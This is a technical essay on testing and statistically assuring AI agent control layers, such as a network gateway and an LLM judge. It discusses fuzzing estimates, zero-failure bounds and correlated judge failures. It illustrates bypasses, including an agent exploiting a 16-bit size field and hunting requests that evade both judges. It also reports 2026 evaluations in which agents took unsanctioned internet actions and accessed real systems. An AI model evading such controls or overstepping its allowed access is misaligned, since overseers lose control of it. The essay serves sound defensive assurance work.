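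Böhme recommends running each test from exactly the same starting state, so that one test can't affect the next. For the gateway, this would hide any fault that depends on earlier events, such as a person withdrawing an approval or the system restarting. The tester can avoid this by treating a whole sequence of events as one input and resetting the gateway only between sequences.

### Counting what appeared once

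Even with a good oracle, a campaign that finds nothing doesn't show how much it missed. *STADS* (Böhme, 2018) adapts a method from ecology to estimate this. Ecologists who survey insects in a rainforest never catch every species, but they can estimate how many they missed from how often each species appears in their catch. Many more species probably remain if many appear only once, but few probably remain if every species appears hundreds of times.

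Böhme treats each input as an insect and the program's behaviour on it as the species. A behaviour might be the path the input takes through the code, together with whether the program crashes. The estimate is then:

chance that the next input shows a new behaviour ≈ f₁ / n,

where n is the number of inputs so far and f₁ is the number of behaviours that exactly one of them showed. Statisticians call this the Good-Turing estimator, and The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* begins its explanation with Alan Turing and the Enigma cipher machine.

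If the n inputs are shuffled into a random order, the last one shows a new behaviour only if none of the others showed it. This is true of exactly f₁ of the n inputs, so the chance that the last input shows a new behaviour is f₁ / n. The next input the fuzzer runs should have about the same chance, which is why f₁ / n works as an estimate.

Suppose a fuzzer sends the gateway 100 million requests, and five behaviours appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next request triggers a new behaviour is 5 in 100 million, or 1 in 20 million. At 1,000 requests a second, the tester would expect to wait about five and a half hours to see one.

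Böhme tried this on libjpeg-turbo, a widely used library for reading images, with a fuzzer called AFL. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found no crashes, but 447 paths had appeared exactly once, so the estimate was 7 in a million. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had appeared exactly once, and the estimate fell to 0.8 in a million.

AFL's display shows the time since the last new path, which was about 18 minutes at the 12-hour mark but only 31 seconds at the 24-hour mark. A tester who relied on this might have thought discoveries were speeding up, when they had slowed to about a ninth of the earlier rate.

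### When the estimate applies to faults

The tester wants to know about faults, but most new behaviours are harmless. If the tester counts a faulty outcome as a behaviour of its own, then after a campaign with no findings, every fault the fuzzer could still trigger is among the unseen behaviours. The next input is therefore no more likely to expose a fault than to show a new behaviour. In the example, the tester could estimate the chance of a fault at no more than about 5 in 100 million.

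This reasoning fails if the oracle can't recognise the fault. An oracle that doesn't check the destination treats requests to "files.example.other.net" the same as requests to a listed host. They might occur thousands of times without adding to f₁, so the estimate could approach zero while the gateway kept sending data to the wrong place.

The estimate can also be too low by chance, particularly if the tester records behaviour too coarsely. Suppose the tester records only whether the gateway allows a request, refuses it or breaks the rule. After 100 requests, the first two outcomes have each appeared many times and the third never has, so f₁ and the estimate are both zero. Yet a fault that affects one request in a thousand has a 90% chance of not appearing in 100 requests. A finer record, such as the path through the code, includes rare behaviours that can appear exactly once, making f₁ greater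 than zero.

A coverage record brings a different problem, because one input usually runs many pieces of code. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, point out that f₁ / n then estimates the average number of new pieces per input, which can be much higher than the probability that an input reaches any new code. In one of their examples, 99 inputs take short paths through a program, and the hundredth runs more than a thousand pieces of code that no earlier input reached. The estimate jumps from 0.04 to 10.21, although a probability cannot exceed 1.

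Their solution is to count the inputs that ran at least one piece of code that no other input ran. The example has three such inputs, so the estimate is 3 in 100. On real programs, this method's median error was a fifth of the old method's. The old method overstated the risk, which would have made testers continue for longer than necessary.

Coverage-guided fuzzing can lead testers to underestimate the remaining risk. The argument about shuffling assumes that every input comes from the same distribution, but these fuzzers change their distribution whenever they keep an input. In the "bad!" example, a fuzzer that changes one character at a time can't get from "xxxx" to "bad!" in one step. Once it has kept "bad?", each try has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing "bad!". The chance of finding the fault has increased during the campaign, but n still includes the early inputs that couldn't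 have found it.

Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021), in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing*, found that estimators designed for fuzzers without feedback substantially underestimate the risk for fuzzers with it. If a tester stops when the estimate falls below an agreed limit, the true risk may not fall below that limit until the campaign has run orders of magnitude longer. The paper proposes estimators that correct for this. A simpler precaution would be to stop adding inputs to the collection partway through the campaign, choose and alter them in a fixed way from then on, and calculate the estimate from that second phase alone.

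### Looking for failures and gaining confidence

Böhme cites Hamlet and Taylor for the view that a fuzzing campaign without findings, however long, gives no confidence that a program has no vulnerabilities. Hamlet and Taylor's own argument, in *Partition Testing Does Not Inspire Confidence* (1990), is narrower. They criticise sorting inputs into groups and testing one or a few from each, as a tester might do with the eight combinations of A, B and C. They regard random testing as the only standard for judging how reliable a program will be in use, provided that the test inputs resemble those it will actually receive.

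They found that grouping inputs carefully helped surprisingly little. In one set of simulations, 32 random tests were as likely to reveal a failure as 25 tests, one from each of 25 groups. Grouping had a clear advantage only when some groups isolated inputs that were especially likely to cause failures. They therefore recommend "suspicion testing", which concentrates on code that has failed before, that someone changed late, or that makes its programmer uneasy. In the gateway, good candidates would be the code that reads host names and the code that runs after a restart.

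The number of tests was a bigger problem. Hamlet and Taylor calculate that passing one test from each of 100 groups gives high confidence only that a program fails less than about once in 25 uses. Showing with 99% confidence that it fails less than once in a million uses would take about 4.6 million random tests, all passing. Ruling out defects altogether would take so many more tests that Hamlet and Taylor consider it impractical.

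A fuzzer can easily run 4.6 million tests, but those tests wouldn't justify the same conclusion. Hamlet and Taylor distinguish testing to find failures, which needs peculiar inputs, from testing to gain confidence, which needs typical ones. Fuzzers produce mostly peculiar inputs, so a campaign without findings doesn't show how often the gateway would fail on an agent's ordinary requests. Böhme's estimate doesn't show this either, because it is about the next input from the same fuzzer.

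Ordinary requests wouldn't be enough to test a control layer, because a bypass may be very rare in normal use and still do great harm. Hamlet and Taylor accept that random testing is poor at finding rare catastrophic failures, and that testers have to construct groups of inputs specifically to look for them.

### The cost of going further

A campaign that finds nothing can be run for longer or on more machines. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, studied the effect of doing so, using more than four years of processor time on almost 300 open-source programs. Doubling the number of machines halved the time needed to find the same bugs, but each additional bug found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines again.

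Suppose a program has three faults left, which random inputs trigger on average once in 10 million, once in 100 million and once in a billion tries. Ten times as many machines would find any given fault ten times faster, but within a fixed time they would typically find only one more fault, because each fault is ten times rarer than the one before.

Böhme and Falk estimated the results of the larger campaigns by rescaling the times from the ones they had run. They assumed that twice the machines produce twice the inputs, with no time lost to coordination. In practice, coordination takes time, so finding further bugs would take even more machines than they estimated.

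Path discovery also slowed in the libjpeg-turbo campaign. Böhme estimated that after one day AFL had found about 98% of the paths it could ever reach, and after seven days 99.7%. It found no crashes in those six additional days.

Attackers also need exponentially more computing power to find more bugs. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google fuzzes its software on 25,000 machines until it stops finding bugs, then uses 2.5 million machines for a month and finds another five critical bugs. After Google fixes these, an attacker who ran the same fuzzer for a month on 250 million machines would find at most five more. A defender who has fuzzed thoroughly is therefore well protected against someone who uses the same fuzzer in the same way, even on far more machines.

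### A quiet fuzzer may be a weak one

A campaign can also find nothing because the fuzzer was unsuitable, the seeds were poor or the run was too short. In one experiment by Klees and colleagues, AFL ran for 13 hours without finding any inputs that crashed gif2png, an image converter, but it had found 39 by 24 hours.

The choice of seed could matter even more. On another program, a variant of AFL found over 1,000 crashing inputs when it started from an empty file, but only 24 when it started from a small valid one. Results also varied between runs with the same settings, because fuzzers make random choices. Several runs with different seeds would therefore be better evidence than one clean run.

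Many published comparisons of fuzzers are unreliable, so choosing a fuzzer that did well in them may not solve the problem. Klees and colleagues reviewed 32 papers and found problems with the evaluation in every one. Many counted crashing inputs rather than bugs, which can greatly inflate the results. In the reviewers' own experiments on one program, nine fixes eliminated 57,142 crashes that AFL's method classed as "unique".

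Practice had not improved much six years later. Schloegel, Bars and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, examined 150 fuzzing papers and found that 63% used no statistical test, 73% gave no measure of uncertainty, and half did not disclose which seeds they used. They also tried to reproduce results from eight papers and could not fully confirm the claims of any. In one case, a fuzzer found the reported crashes in a program only when Schloegel and colleagues artificially lowered the memory limit, a step the paper hadn't mentioned. On three programs, the same fuzzer reported many more "unique" crashes than AFL but found only three underlying bugs, while AFL found four.

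Developers can check a fuzzer on mutants of their own control layer, as they would check a test suite, using the same seeds, oracle and time limit as in the real campaign. If the fuzzer doesn't detect a missing size check in a mutant, its failure to find faults in the real gateway shows very little. If it does detect it, the result is encouraging but limited, because planted faults tend to be easier to find than real ones. Schloegel and colleagues note that researchers now consider a once-popular set of test programs flawed for this reason.

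### The estimate depends on who is searching

A fuzzer's search space is the set of inputs it can produce by applying its mutations to its seeds. Böhme stresses that his statistical claims hold only within that space. Liyanage, Böhme and colleagues (2023) note in *Reachable Coverage* that a fuzzer cannot find a bug in code it cannot reach, however long the campaign lasts. If the tester fuzzes only the gateway, the agent's shell tool is outside the search space, so the campaign's estimates don't apply to it.

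Another searcher may explore the same software very differently. In April 2026, Carlini and colleagues published results for Anthropic's models on software from OSS-Fuzz, a Google project that continuously fuzzes open-source programs. The researchers ran each model once on each of about 7,000 entry points and graded the worst crash from each run on a five-tier severity scale. Claude Mythos Preview produced 595 crashes in the two lowest tiers. Two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, each produced 150 to 175 crashes in the lowest tier and about 100 in the second-lowest.

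These counts don't separate new bugs from known ones, so they don't measure how much the fuzzers had missed. They do show that a different model can find more than twice as many crashes in the same software. In the team's searches for unknown bugs, the models also worked differently from a fuzzer. They read the source code, formed a hypothesis about where a bug might be, and ran the program to check it.

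A low estimate from fuzzing therefore doesn't put a limit on what a capable agent could find. Suppose the fuzzer never produces requests longer than 10,000 bytes. Its estimate of 5 in 100 million may be correct for such requests. But an agent could read the gateway's code, see that it stores the size as a 16-bit number, and get past the size limit with a single request of 66,036 bytes.

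## How many runs without a failure are enough?

If a developer runs an agent behind a control layer several hundred times and sees no forbidden action take effect, those runs put an upper limit on how often such failures are likely to happen, even though they don't cover every input. The limit holds only if future runs resemble the tested ones. It can apply to ordinary use, whereas the estimate from behaviours seen only once applies to a fuzzer's inputs.

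### The zero-failure bound

Suppose a forbidden action has the same probability p of taking effect in every run, and no run affects another. Then one run is clean with probability 1 − p, and n runs are all clean with probability (1 − p)ⁿ.

If p is 1 in 1,000, a hundred runs will all be clean about 90% of the time, so a hundred clean runs are hardly any evidence against that rate. The tester has to continue until a clean record would be surprising. If "surprising" means a chance of 5% or less, the number of runs must satisfy (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives

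n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p.

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a rate of 1 in 1,000, the exact answer is 2,995 runs. For 1 in 100 it is 299, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) gives the same figure for prompts designed to make a model misbehave. Conversely, after n runs without a failure, a tester can say with 95% confidence that p is at most about 3/n. At 99% confidence the 3 becomes 4.6, which is why Hamlet and Taylor needed 4.6 million tests for a rate of one in a million.

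Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that "95% confidence" in a limit on the failure rate means that if the true rate were above the limit, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. People often misread it as a 95% chance that the true rate is below the limit, but that chance also depends on what the developer had reason to believe before testing.

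Test records with no failures are sometimes misleading. *What Structurally Breaks an Agent?* (2026) describes an experiment with an outcome whose known probability was 1 in 70, or 1.43%. The outcome never appeared in 256 runs, which had about a 2.5% chance of happening. The zero-failure bound would have put the rate below 1.17%, which excludes the true value. A resampling method did worse, showing no uncertainty because it could only redraw outcomes that had already appeared.

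The record must also be complete. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) points out that "passed N tests" is too vague to support a claim about reliability, and that the evidence should be N successive clean runs with no failures observed elsewhere. Otherwise, a tester whose 4,000th run failed could report only the 6,000 clean runs that followed.

### Two figures from 2026

In 2026, AISI found that agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber evaluation, or 8.2%. At that rate, 20 runs would show no such action about 18% of the time, and a tester would need 36 runs for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, so the figure measures how often agents acted outside their remit, not how often a control layer failed to stop them.

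The 122 runs were not identical trials, because they covered seven models and two simulated networks, and some used misconfigured prompts that made the task look impossible by the intended route. Nine of the 10 affected runs were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and the other was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. At those rates, the chance that 20 runs would all be clean is less than 1% for Mythos 5 and about 56% for Sol. The other five models had no affected runs, but they shared only 44 runs. If each had about nine, the zero-failure bound on any one model's rate would be roughly 28%.

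The runs weren't independent either, since some agents found and used material that an earlier agent had left online. The 18% therefore shows how easily a small evaluation can miss a fairly common problem, but it is not a prediction for any particular model.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gives a much lower rate. The company reviewed 141,006 runs in which its models could have obtained internet access and found three incidents of unauthorised access to real systems. At a rate of three in 141,006, a thousand runs would include no incident about 98% of the time. One of the incidents involved four runs, so six runs were affected, and using that count lowers the figure to about 96%.

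Anthropic later discovered that its first search had missed a set of transcripts containing a fourth incident, which brought the total to seven affected runs. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. A rate of seven in 481 million would be almost 3,000 times lower than six in 141,006, but the larger collection included many transcripts from other kinds of work. A failure rate is meaningful only if the failure could have happened in the runs counted and someone would have noticed it.

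### From one run to many

A low failure rate per run can still mean frequent failures when an agent runs often. If p is the chance of failure in one run, the chance of at least one failure in n runs is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. It takes 2,995 runs without a failure to rule out a rate of 1 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. An operator who ran the agent 1,000 times a day at that rate would see at least one failure on 63% of days.

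When a failure requires several steps, it matters whether an agent keeps its progress between attempts. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task with four steps that an agent must complete in order. An evaluator starts the agent at each step ten times, and all 40 attempts fail. The evaluator wants 97.5% confidence that the agent, once deployed, has at most a 1% chance of completing the whole task.

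If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, the 40 results support that claim for up to 169 attempts, counting each try at a single step as one attempt. If the agent keeps the steps it has completed, they support it for only 10 attempts. When success at each step is rare, the risk grows roughly in proportion to the number of attempts if the agent has to start over, but with the fourth power of that number if it keeps its progress.

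Testers usually give an agent a fresh environment for each run. In use, the agent may keep files, notes or passwords from earlier work, so the second case is more realistic. Neither figure applies if the agent finds a way to skip a step, or if it succeeds more often in use than it did from the evaluator's prepared starting points.

### Rates too low to test

For some systems, even one failure in a million runs would be unacceptable. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli, 1993) examines the requirement that aircraft software have at most a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that only just met this requirement would run, on average, for about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before its first failure. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce the average wait to 114 years, and a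 single failure would still give only a very rough estimate of the failure rate.

Butler and Finelli also considered whether developers could fix faults as they found them and extrapolate from the improvement. In one program, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would need 23 fixes to reach the required rate, and finding the last of those faults would take about 340,000 years.

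Littlewood and Strigini (1993) likewise argued that nobody can show such low rates by testing alone, partly because a clean record is weak evidence about a longer period that follows it. For example, suppose that before testing, every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n clean runs, the chance that the next n will also be clean is (n + 1)/(2n + 1), or just over one half. Ten years without a failure would then give only about even odds of another ten. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 also recognises that ultra-high reliability is very difficult to demonstrate by probabilistic testing.

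The number of runs that is practical depends heavily on how long each one takes. At 1,000 requests a second, the gateway could process the three billion requests needed for a limit of one in a billion in about five weeks. If a complete agent run takes an hour, a limit of one in a million would require about 340 years on one machine. Butler and Finelli acknowledge that fast testing can make very low rates measurable for systems that receive inputs slowly in use, but add that testers must also determine whether each answer is right. For the gateway, testers would need a reliable oracle for the three billion requests, and those requests would have to resemble the ones it receives in use.

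### Adding what the developer already knows

Developers usually have some evidence about a system's reliability before they test it. They may have inspected the code, used a careful development process or proved some of the code's properties. Bayesian inference can combine this evidence with runs without a failure. It starts with a prior, a probability for each possible failure rate before testing, and adjusts those probabilities based on the results.

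Choosing the prior is difficult. With few or no failures in the data, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few experts can justify a probability for every possible failure rate. In conservative Bayesian inference, the expert states only what they can defend, and the method uses whichever prior consistent with that statement gives the most pessimistic answer.

In the version by Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, the expert supplies a single number, P, the probability that the software has no relevant faults. If it has none, it never fails. They proved that the worst case otherwise is a single failure rate, q. After n clean runs, the chance that the next m will also be clean is

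[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ].

The method then uses the q that makes this as small as possible. If q were high, the software would probably have failed already, and if it were tiny, the next m runs would probably be clean anyway, so the worst value lies in between. With P = 50%, 1,000 clean runs and 1,000 still to come, the worst q is about 1 in 1,100. The table gives the formula's worst-case results after 1,000 clean runs.

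| Further runs | Chance of no failure if P = 50% | Chance of no failure if P = 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 97.4% | 99.6% |
| 1,000 | 82.8% | 97.4% |
| 10,000 | about 60% | 92.7% |
| No limit | 50% | 90% |

Clean runs help most when the period ahead is short compared with the period already tested. Over longer periods, the guarantee falls back towards P. If P is zero, 1,000 clean runs give no useful worst-case guarantee for the next 1,000.

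The method therefore needs a well-supported P, which is hard to obtain. A developer might point to similar products that have shown no faults, but nobody can be certain that they had none. Strigini and Povyakalo suggest avoiding this problem by having the expert claim only that the software is free of faults or very close to it. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) proposed experiments to test whether confidence gained from following standards leads to sound predictions.

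Zhao and Salako's team used a different prior for self-driving cars. It combines a stated confidence that the failure rate is below an engineering goal with the lowest failure rate that current technology could achieve. Their version can also handle a few observed failures, which matters because self-driving cars crash. Salako and Muhammad (2025) have since extended the method in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, deriving worst-case predictions for further collections of priors.

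For the claim that a control layer has no bypass paths, P has to account for missed routes as well as faults in the code. A developer who thinks there is a 10% chance that the inventory omits a route can't set P above 90%, even if the gateway's code is certainly correct. Clean runs through the gateway don't justify raising P above 90%, because they don't test other routes.

### What the calculations assume

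The zero-failure bound assumes independent runs. Sending the gateway the same request 3,000 times from the same starting state amounts to one test. Agent runs can have a milder form of this problem. If 300 clean runs consist of ten tasks repeated 30 times each, and the task alone determines whether the agent does something forbidden, the tester has ten independent results, and the upper limit on the failure rate is 26% instead of 1%. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that, in the worst case, ignoring even slight correlations between failures can lead to seriously misplaced confidence.

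The system must also stay the same across the runs. If a developer edits the gateway's code or its list of hosts, the earlier clean runs tested a different system. Restarting the count from zero after each repair can be too generous, because a failure is also evidence about how well the developers built the rest of the system. Zhao and Salako's team let an assessor count some of the old evidence after a change, but only if the assessor can justify a belief about how the new failure rate relates to the old one.

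Finally, the test inputs must follow the operational profile, the probability distribution of inputs the system receives in use. For example, the gateway that records sizes as a 16-bit number fails when an unapproved request is addressed to a listed host and has a size that the gateway wrongly records as small. If one in a million ordinary requests is like this, p is one in a million, and three thousand typical requests would almost certainly include none of them. If a new task made such requests a thousand times more common, p would rise to one in a thousand, even though nobody had changed the gateway.

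A new model can change the profile in the same way, because the model writes the requests. In a simulated version of one of its 2026 incidents, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. A rate measured with one model doesn't apply to its replacement, which could do better or worse.

Even with one model, a single good run can be luck. In one of the real incidents, a research model stopped when it realised that its target was real, but it continued in most of Anthropic's reruns from earlier points. Anthropic says that building evaluations that represent how a system behaves in deployment is an open research problem.

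### When someone is looking for the fault

An adversary chooses inputs rather than drawing them from the operational profile. Someone who knows about the 16-bit fault can trigger it every time, which raises p from one in a million to 1. The adversary may be an outsider who plants instructions in a web page, or the agent itself if it is trying to get past the gate. The clean runs therefore only put a bound on how often the fault appears by accident.

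Defences that passed a fixed set of attacks have failed once attackers adapted to them. Singh (2026) proved in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that no finite assessment, however strict, can rule out an adversary that stays inactive until the system is approved.

P is more robust than a measured failure rate because an adversary can't find a bypass path in a control layer that has none, whatever inputs they choose. Strigini and Povyakalo note that a probability of having no faults carries over to a new use, provided that the range of inputs and the required responses are the same. Except for the bottom row, their table of future clean runs doesn't carry over to use against a determined adversary, because it assumes that a faulty system fails at a constant rate.

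Adversarial testing, in which people or programs try to defeat the control layer, still provides evidence, but a failure rate is a poor way to report it, even with the number of attempts included. Kaur shows that the value of a clean result depends on how much more often the testing method would succeed against an unsafe system than against a safe one. If a method succeeds 90% of the time against unsafe systems and 10% of the time against safe ones, one clean attempt gives as much evidence as about 4,400 clean prompts from a benchmark where those rates are 0.1% and 0.05%.

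Nobody knows these rates for a real control layer. But developers can check a team of testers as they would check a fuzzer, by planting a fault in a version of the layer and seeing whether the team finds it without being told about it.

A more informative report would state the testers' effort, skill and access along with the result. For example, it might read: "Three network security specialists each spent 40 hours attacking this version. They had the source code and could run commands on the agent's machine. A recorder outside that machine detected no forbidden data sent to the network." A reader could then judge whether a likely adversary would have more time, better tools or different access. The same result from testers who could only type prompts to the agent would be much weaker evidence about an agent that can run commands.

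## What changes when a check is a learned model or several checks are combined?

The gateway's three-part rule does not check what a request contains. An unapproved request of 500 bytes to a listed host could carry a password, and the rule would allow it. Nobody can write a simple rule for "contains confidential information", so developers often use a learned model, which gets its behaviour from training instead of written rules. Suppose the gateway's developers add a judge, a language model that reads each unapproved request and outputs "allow" or "refuse". An unapproved request now goes out only if both the three-part rule and the judge allow it. Adding the judge can only reduce the number of forbidden requests that get through, but it is hard to show by how much.

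### Coverage for neural networks

Code coverage is almost meaningless for the judge. Its code consists mainly of multiplications and additions that run for every request, so a single test can bring statement coverage close to 100%. But whether the judge allows or refuses a request depends on billions of numbers, called weights, set during training.

*DeepXplore* (2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of a neural network's neurons that a test suite covers. Neurons are the network's many small units, each of which turns several numbers into one. A suite covers a neuron if at least one test pushes the neuron's output above a chosen threshold. A standard set of 10,000 images of handwritten digits covered between 57.7% and 83.6% of the neurons in each of three networks, so the measure at least left room for a better suite to score higher.

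Neuron coverage, the share of neurons whose activation exceeds a threshold, depends heavily on the threshold chosen. *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gives a six-neuron example in which coverage falls from 67% to 17% when the threshold rises from 0 to 0.75. The researchers also generated 2,095 test suites for eight networks, using images altered to cause wrong answers. Of 64 results, only 2 showed a strong positive link between neuron coverage and the errors a suite exposed, while 33 showed a negative link. Raising coverage also tended to make the images less realistic.

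Research on neuron coverage had the same problem with suite size as research on code coverage. Earlier experiments had added altered images to a test set and treated the rise in coverage as a sign that the measure responds to errors. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Neural Network Test Coverage*, showed that adding ordinary images also raises coverage. Adding 5,000 of them to a set of 5,000 raised one measure from 58.5% to 64.5%, compared with 63.8% for altered images. When they compared sets of equal size, the neuron-based measures generally did not track errors. A measure of how far inputs differ from the training data did better, but only on some of the networks.

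Newer measures have problems too. A leading one from 2023 uses the spread of neurons' outputs instead of a threshold. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* that adding tests can lower it. If two tests give outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100, but adding two tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. The measure also has no maximum, so no score corresponds to full coverage.

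In *Antidote or Placebo?* (2026), Ren, Song and colleagues tried seven coverage measures on language models, including older families such as BERT and GPT-2. Inputs that caused errors added only 0.32% more coverage than inputs with random noise. The measures usually rose with the variety of the inputs, so they could help a tester notice a repetitive suite. But they offer little reason to believe that a suite with high neuron coverage would expose a judge's mistakes.

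### One request, several verdicts

A tester can work out the right answer for the three-part rule from three facts. To test the judge, someone has to decide whether each test request contains confidential information, and people may disagree about whether a customer's first name or a half-finished price list counts.

Like most language models, the judge may also give different answers to the same request. Developers can't always turn this randomness off. Yadav (2026), in *Generated Evaluation Suites as Diversity-Driven Search for Real Agent Regressions*, had to leave it on because the model under test did not accept the setting that minimises it. If the judge refuses a forbidden request 95% of the time, a single test of that request will probably pass, but an agent that sends it 20 times has a 64% chance of bypassing the judge at least once.

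The usual remedy is to run each test many times and judge the pass rate. *AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes three verdicts for agent tests: pass, fail and inconclusive. The verdict depends on a confidence interval, which is a range of true pass rates consistent with the results. In a simple version, the test passes if the whole interval lies above the required rate, fails if the whole interval lies below it, and is inconclusive otherwise.

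For example, the developers might require the judge to refuse a particular request at least 90% of the time. If it refuses 19 times out of 20, the 95% interval runs from about 76% to 99%, so the result is inconclusive. If it refuses 190 times out of 200, the observed rate is the same, but the interval narrows to 91% to 97%, so the test passes.

Repeating a test is expensive when each run involves a whole agent. Bhardwaj calculates that a tester needs about 100 runs per scenario to detect a ten-point drop in the pass rate, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing a real drop. At $5 to $15 per run, testing fifty scenarios would take 5,000 runs and cost $25,000 to $75,000. Testers can save money by checking the evidence after every run and stopping once it is strong enough. In experiments with five models, this reduced the number of runs by 78%.

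These methods work better for changes in ordinary performance than for containment. A company may accept an agent that sends 7% of support tickets to the wrong department, but a 90% threshold for refusing to send a password would allow one leak in ten attempts. By the zero-failure bound, a 99.9% threshold would require about 3,000 runs without a failure, and those runs would cover only one request.

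### Seven faults in an airline agent

Even with a sensible threshold, an average over many scenarios can hide a serious fault. Yadav planted seven faults, one at a time, in the configuration of an airline's customer service agent and tested it with two suites. One had 50 handwritten scenarios, and the other had 90 that a language model generated from the airline's policy and the descriptions of the agent's tools. Each scenario ran once per configuration. A suite counted as detecting a fault if its pass rate fell by more than ten percentage points and the 95% interval for the change excluded zero.

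| Planted fault | Handwritten suite: change in points | Generated suite: change in points |
|---|---|---|
| Delete the 24-hour cancellation rule | +6 | −4 |
| Reverse a condition in the policy | −6 | 0 |
| Remove the tool that cancels reservations | +4 | −8 |
| Rename a tool's parameter | −12 | −10 |
| Transfer every customer to a human | +2 | −14 |
| Keep only the first 40% of the policy | −14 | −2 |
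| Keep only the last four turns of the conversation | +8 | +4 |

The generated suite detected one fault, the transfer of every customer. The handwritten suite detected none, as its two largest falls didn't count as detections because their intervals included zero.

Yadav explains most of these results with a ceiling that a tester can calculate before planting any fault. If a suite has N scenarios, and b of the scenarios affected by a fault would normally pass, the fault can lower the pass rate by at most b/N through those scenarios. The cancellation tool mattered in 12 of the generated scenarios, and the normal agent passed 8 of them. Removing the tool made all 8 fail, but 8 out of 90 is only 8.9 points, below the threshold. Yadav could trace the affected scenarios for five of the faults, and four of those faults had ceilings of ten points or less on both suites.

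Three of the affected scenarios in the handwritten suite had passed with the tool, and all three failed when it was removed. The total number of passes still rose from 25 to 27 out of 50, because other scenarios happened to go better on that run. When Yadav reran the normal agent, two of the three scenarios failed, so their original passes had been partly luck.

The same thing could happen to the gateway. If 2 of 100 scenarios involve sending a password to a listed host, failing both lowers the pass rate by only two points, even if the judge has stopped working altogether. Developers should therefore report a separate pass rate for the scenarios that test each restriction. When Yadav did this, removing the cancellation tool lowered the pass rate on the relevant scenarios by 43 points in the handwritten suite and 67 in the generated one. Yadav chose these separate scores after seeing the main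 results, and the experiment had only one example of each kind of fault, so the figures illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

The choice of oracle affected the results too. Yadav checked 488 conversations with both an exact check of the final booking data and a language-model judge, and the two agreed on only 75%. When the right outcome was to leave the booking unchanged, the exact check could not detect the fault that transferred every customer, because a transfer also leaves the booking unchanged. The judge detected that fault more easily. But the same model served as the agent, the simulated customer and the judge, so all three could have had the same blind spots.

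### Two checks that each miss 1%

Developers who doubt one check often add another. Suppose tests show that the judge misses 1% of requests containing confidential information, and that a second judge from a different company also misses 1%. If the misses are independent, both judges miss 1% of 1%, or 0.01%. If both miss the same requests, the rate stays at 1%.

Suppose two judges each miss 100 of 10,000 forbidden requests, and a request gets through only if both miss it. About 1 request gets through if their misses are independent, and 100 get through if they miss the same ones. Testing each judge separately can't distinguish these cases, because each judge misses 100 requests in both.

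Engineers faced this question long before language models. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, and the system uses the majority answer. Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether such programs fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their outputs with a reference program's.

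The versions were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time. Two or more versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected if the failures had been independent. Eight versions failed at once on two of those inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence with 99% confidence.

Programs written at different universities shared some of the same failures. For example, when checking whether three points lie on a straight line, more than one programmer handled only one of the two angles at which they do. Knight and Leveson attributed this to a poor understanding of geometry, not to the specification. They cautioned that they had studied a single small problem, and that their result did not make N-version programming useless but meant that the gain could be smaller than the independence calculation predicts.

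### Inputs that are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already explained how programs can fail together even if their authors never communicate. Let θ(x) be the share of all the programs that people might write for a task that would fail on input x. If someone picks two of these programs at random, both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, the chance that both fail is

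p² + Var(θ),

where p is the average of θ, and Var(θ) is its variance, a measure of how much difficulty differs between inputs. A variance is never negative, and it is zero only if practically every input is equally hard. So under this model, independence requires equal difficulty.

The table applies this to two judges that each miss 1% of forbidden requests on average.

| Which requests are hard | Chance that one judge misses a hard request | Chance that both miss, over all requests |
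|---|---|---|
| All equally | 1% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10, with the rest always caught | 10% | 0.1% |
| 1 in 50, with the rest always caught | 50% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100, with the rest always caught | 100% | 1% |

An agent trying to get a password out would look for the hard requests. In the third row, one in four of those could get past both judges, compared with 0.5% of all forbidden requests.

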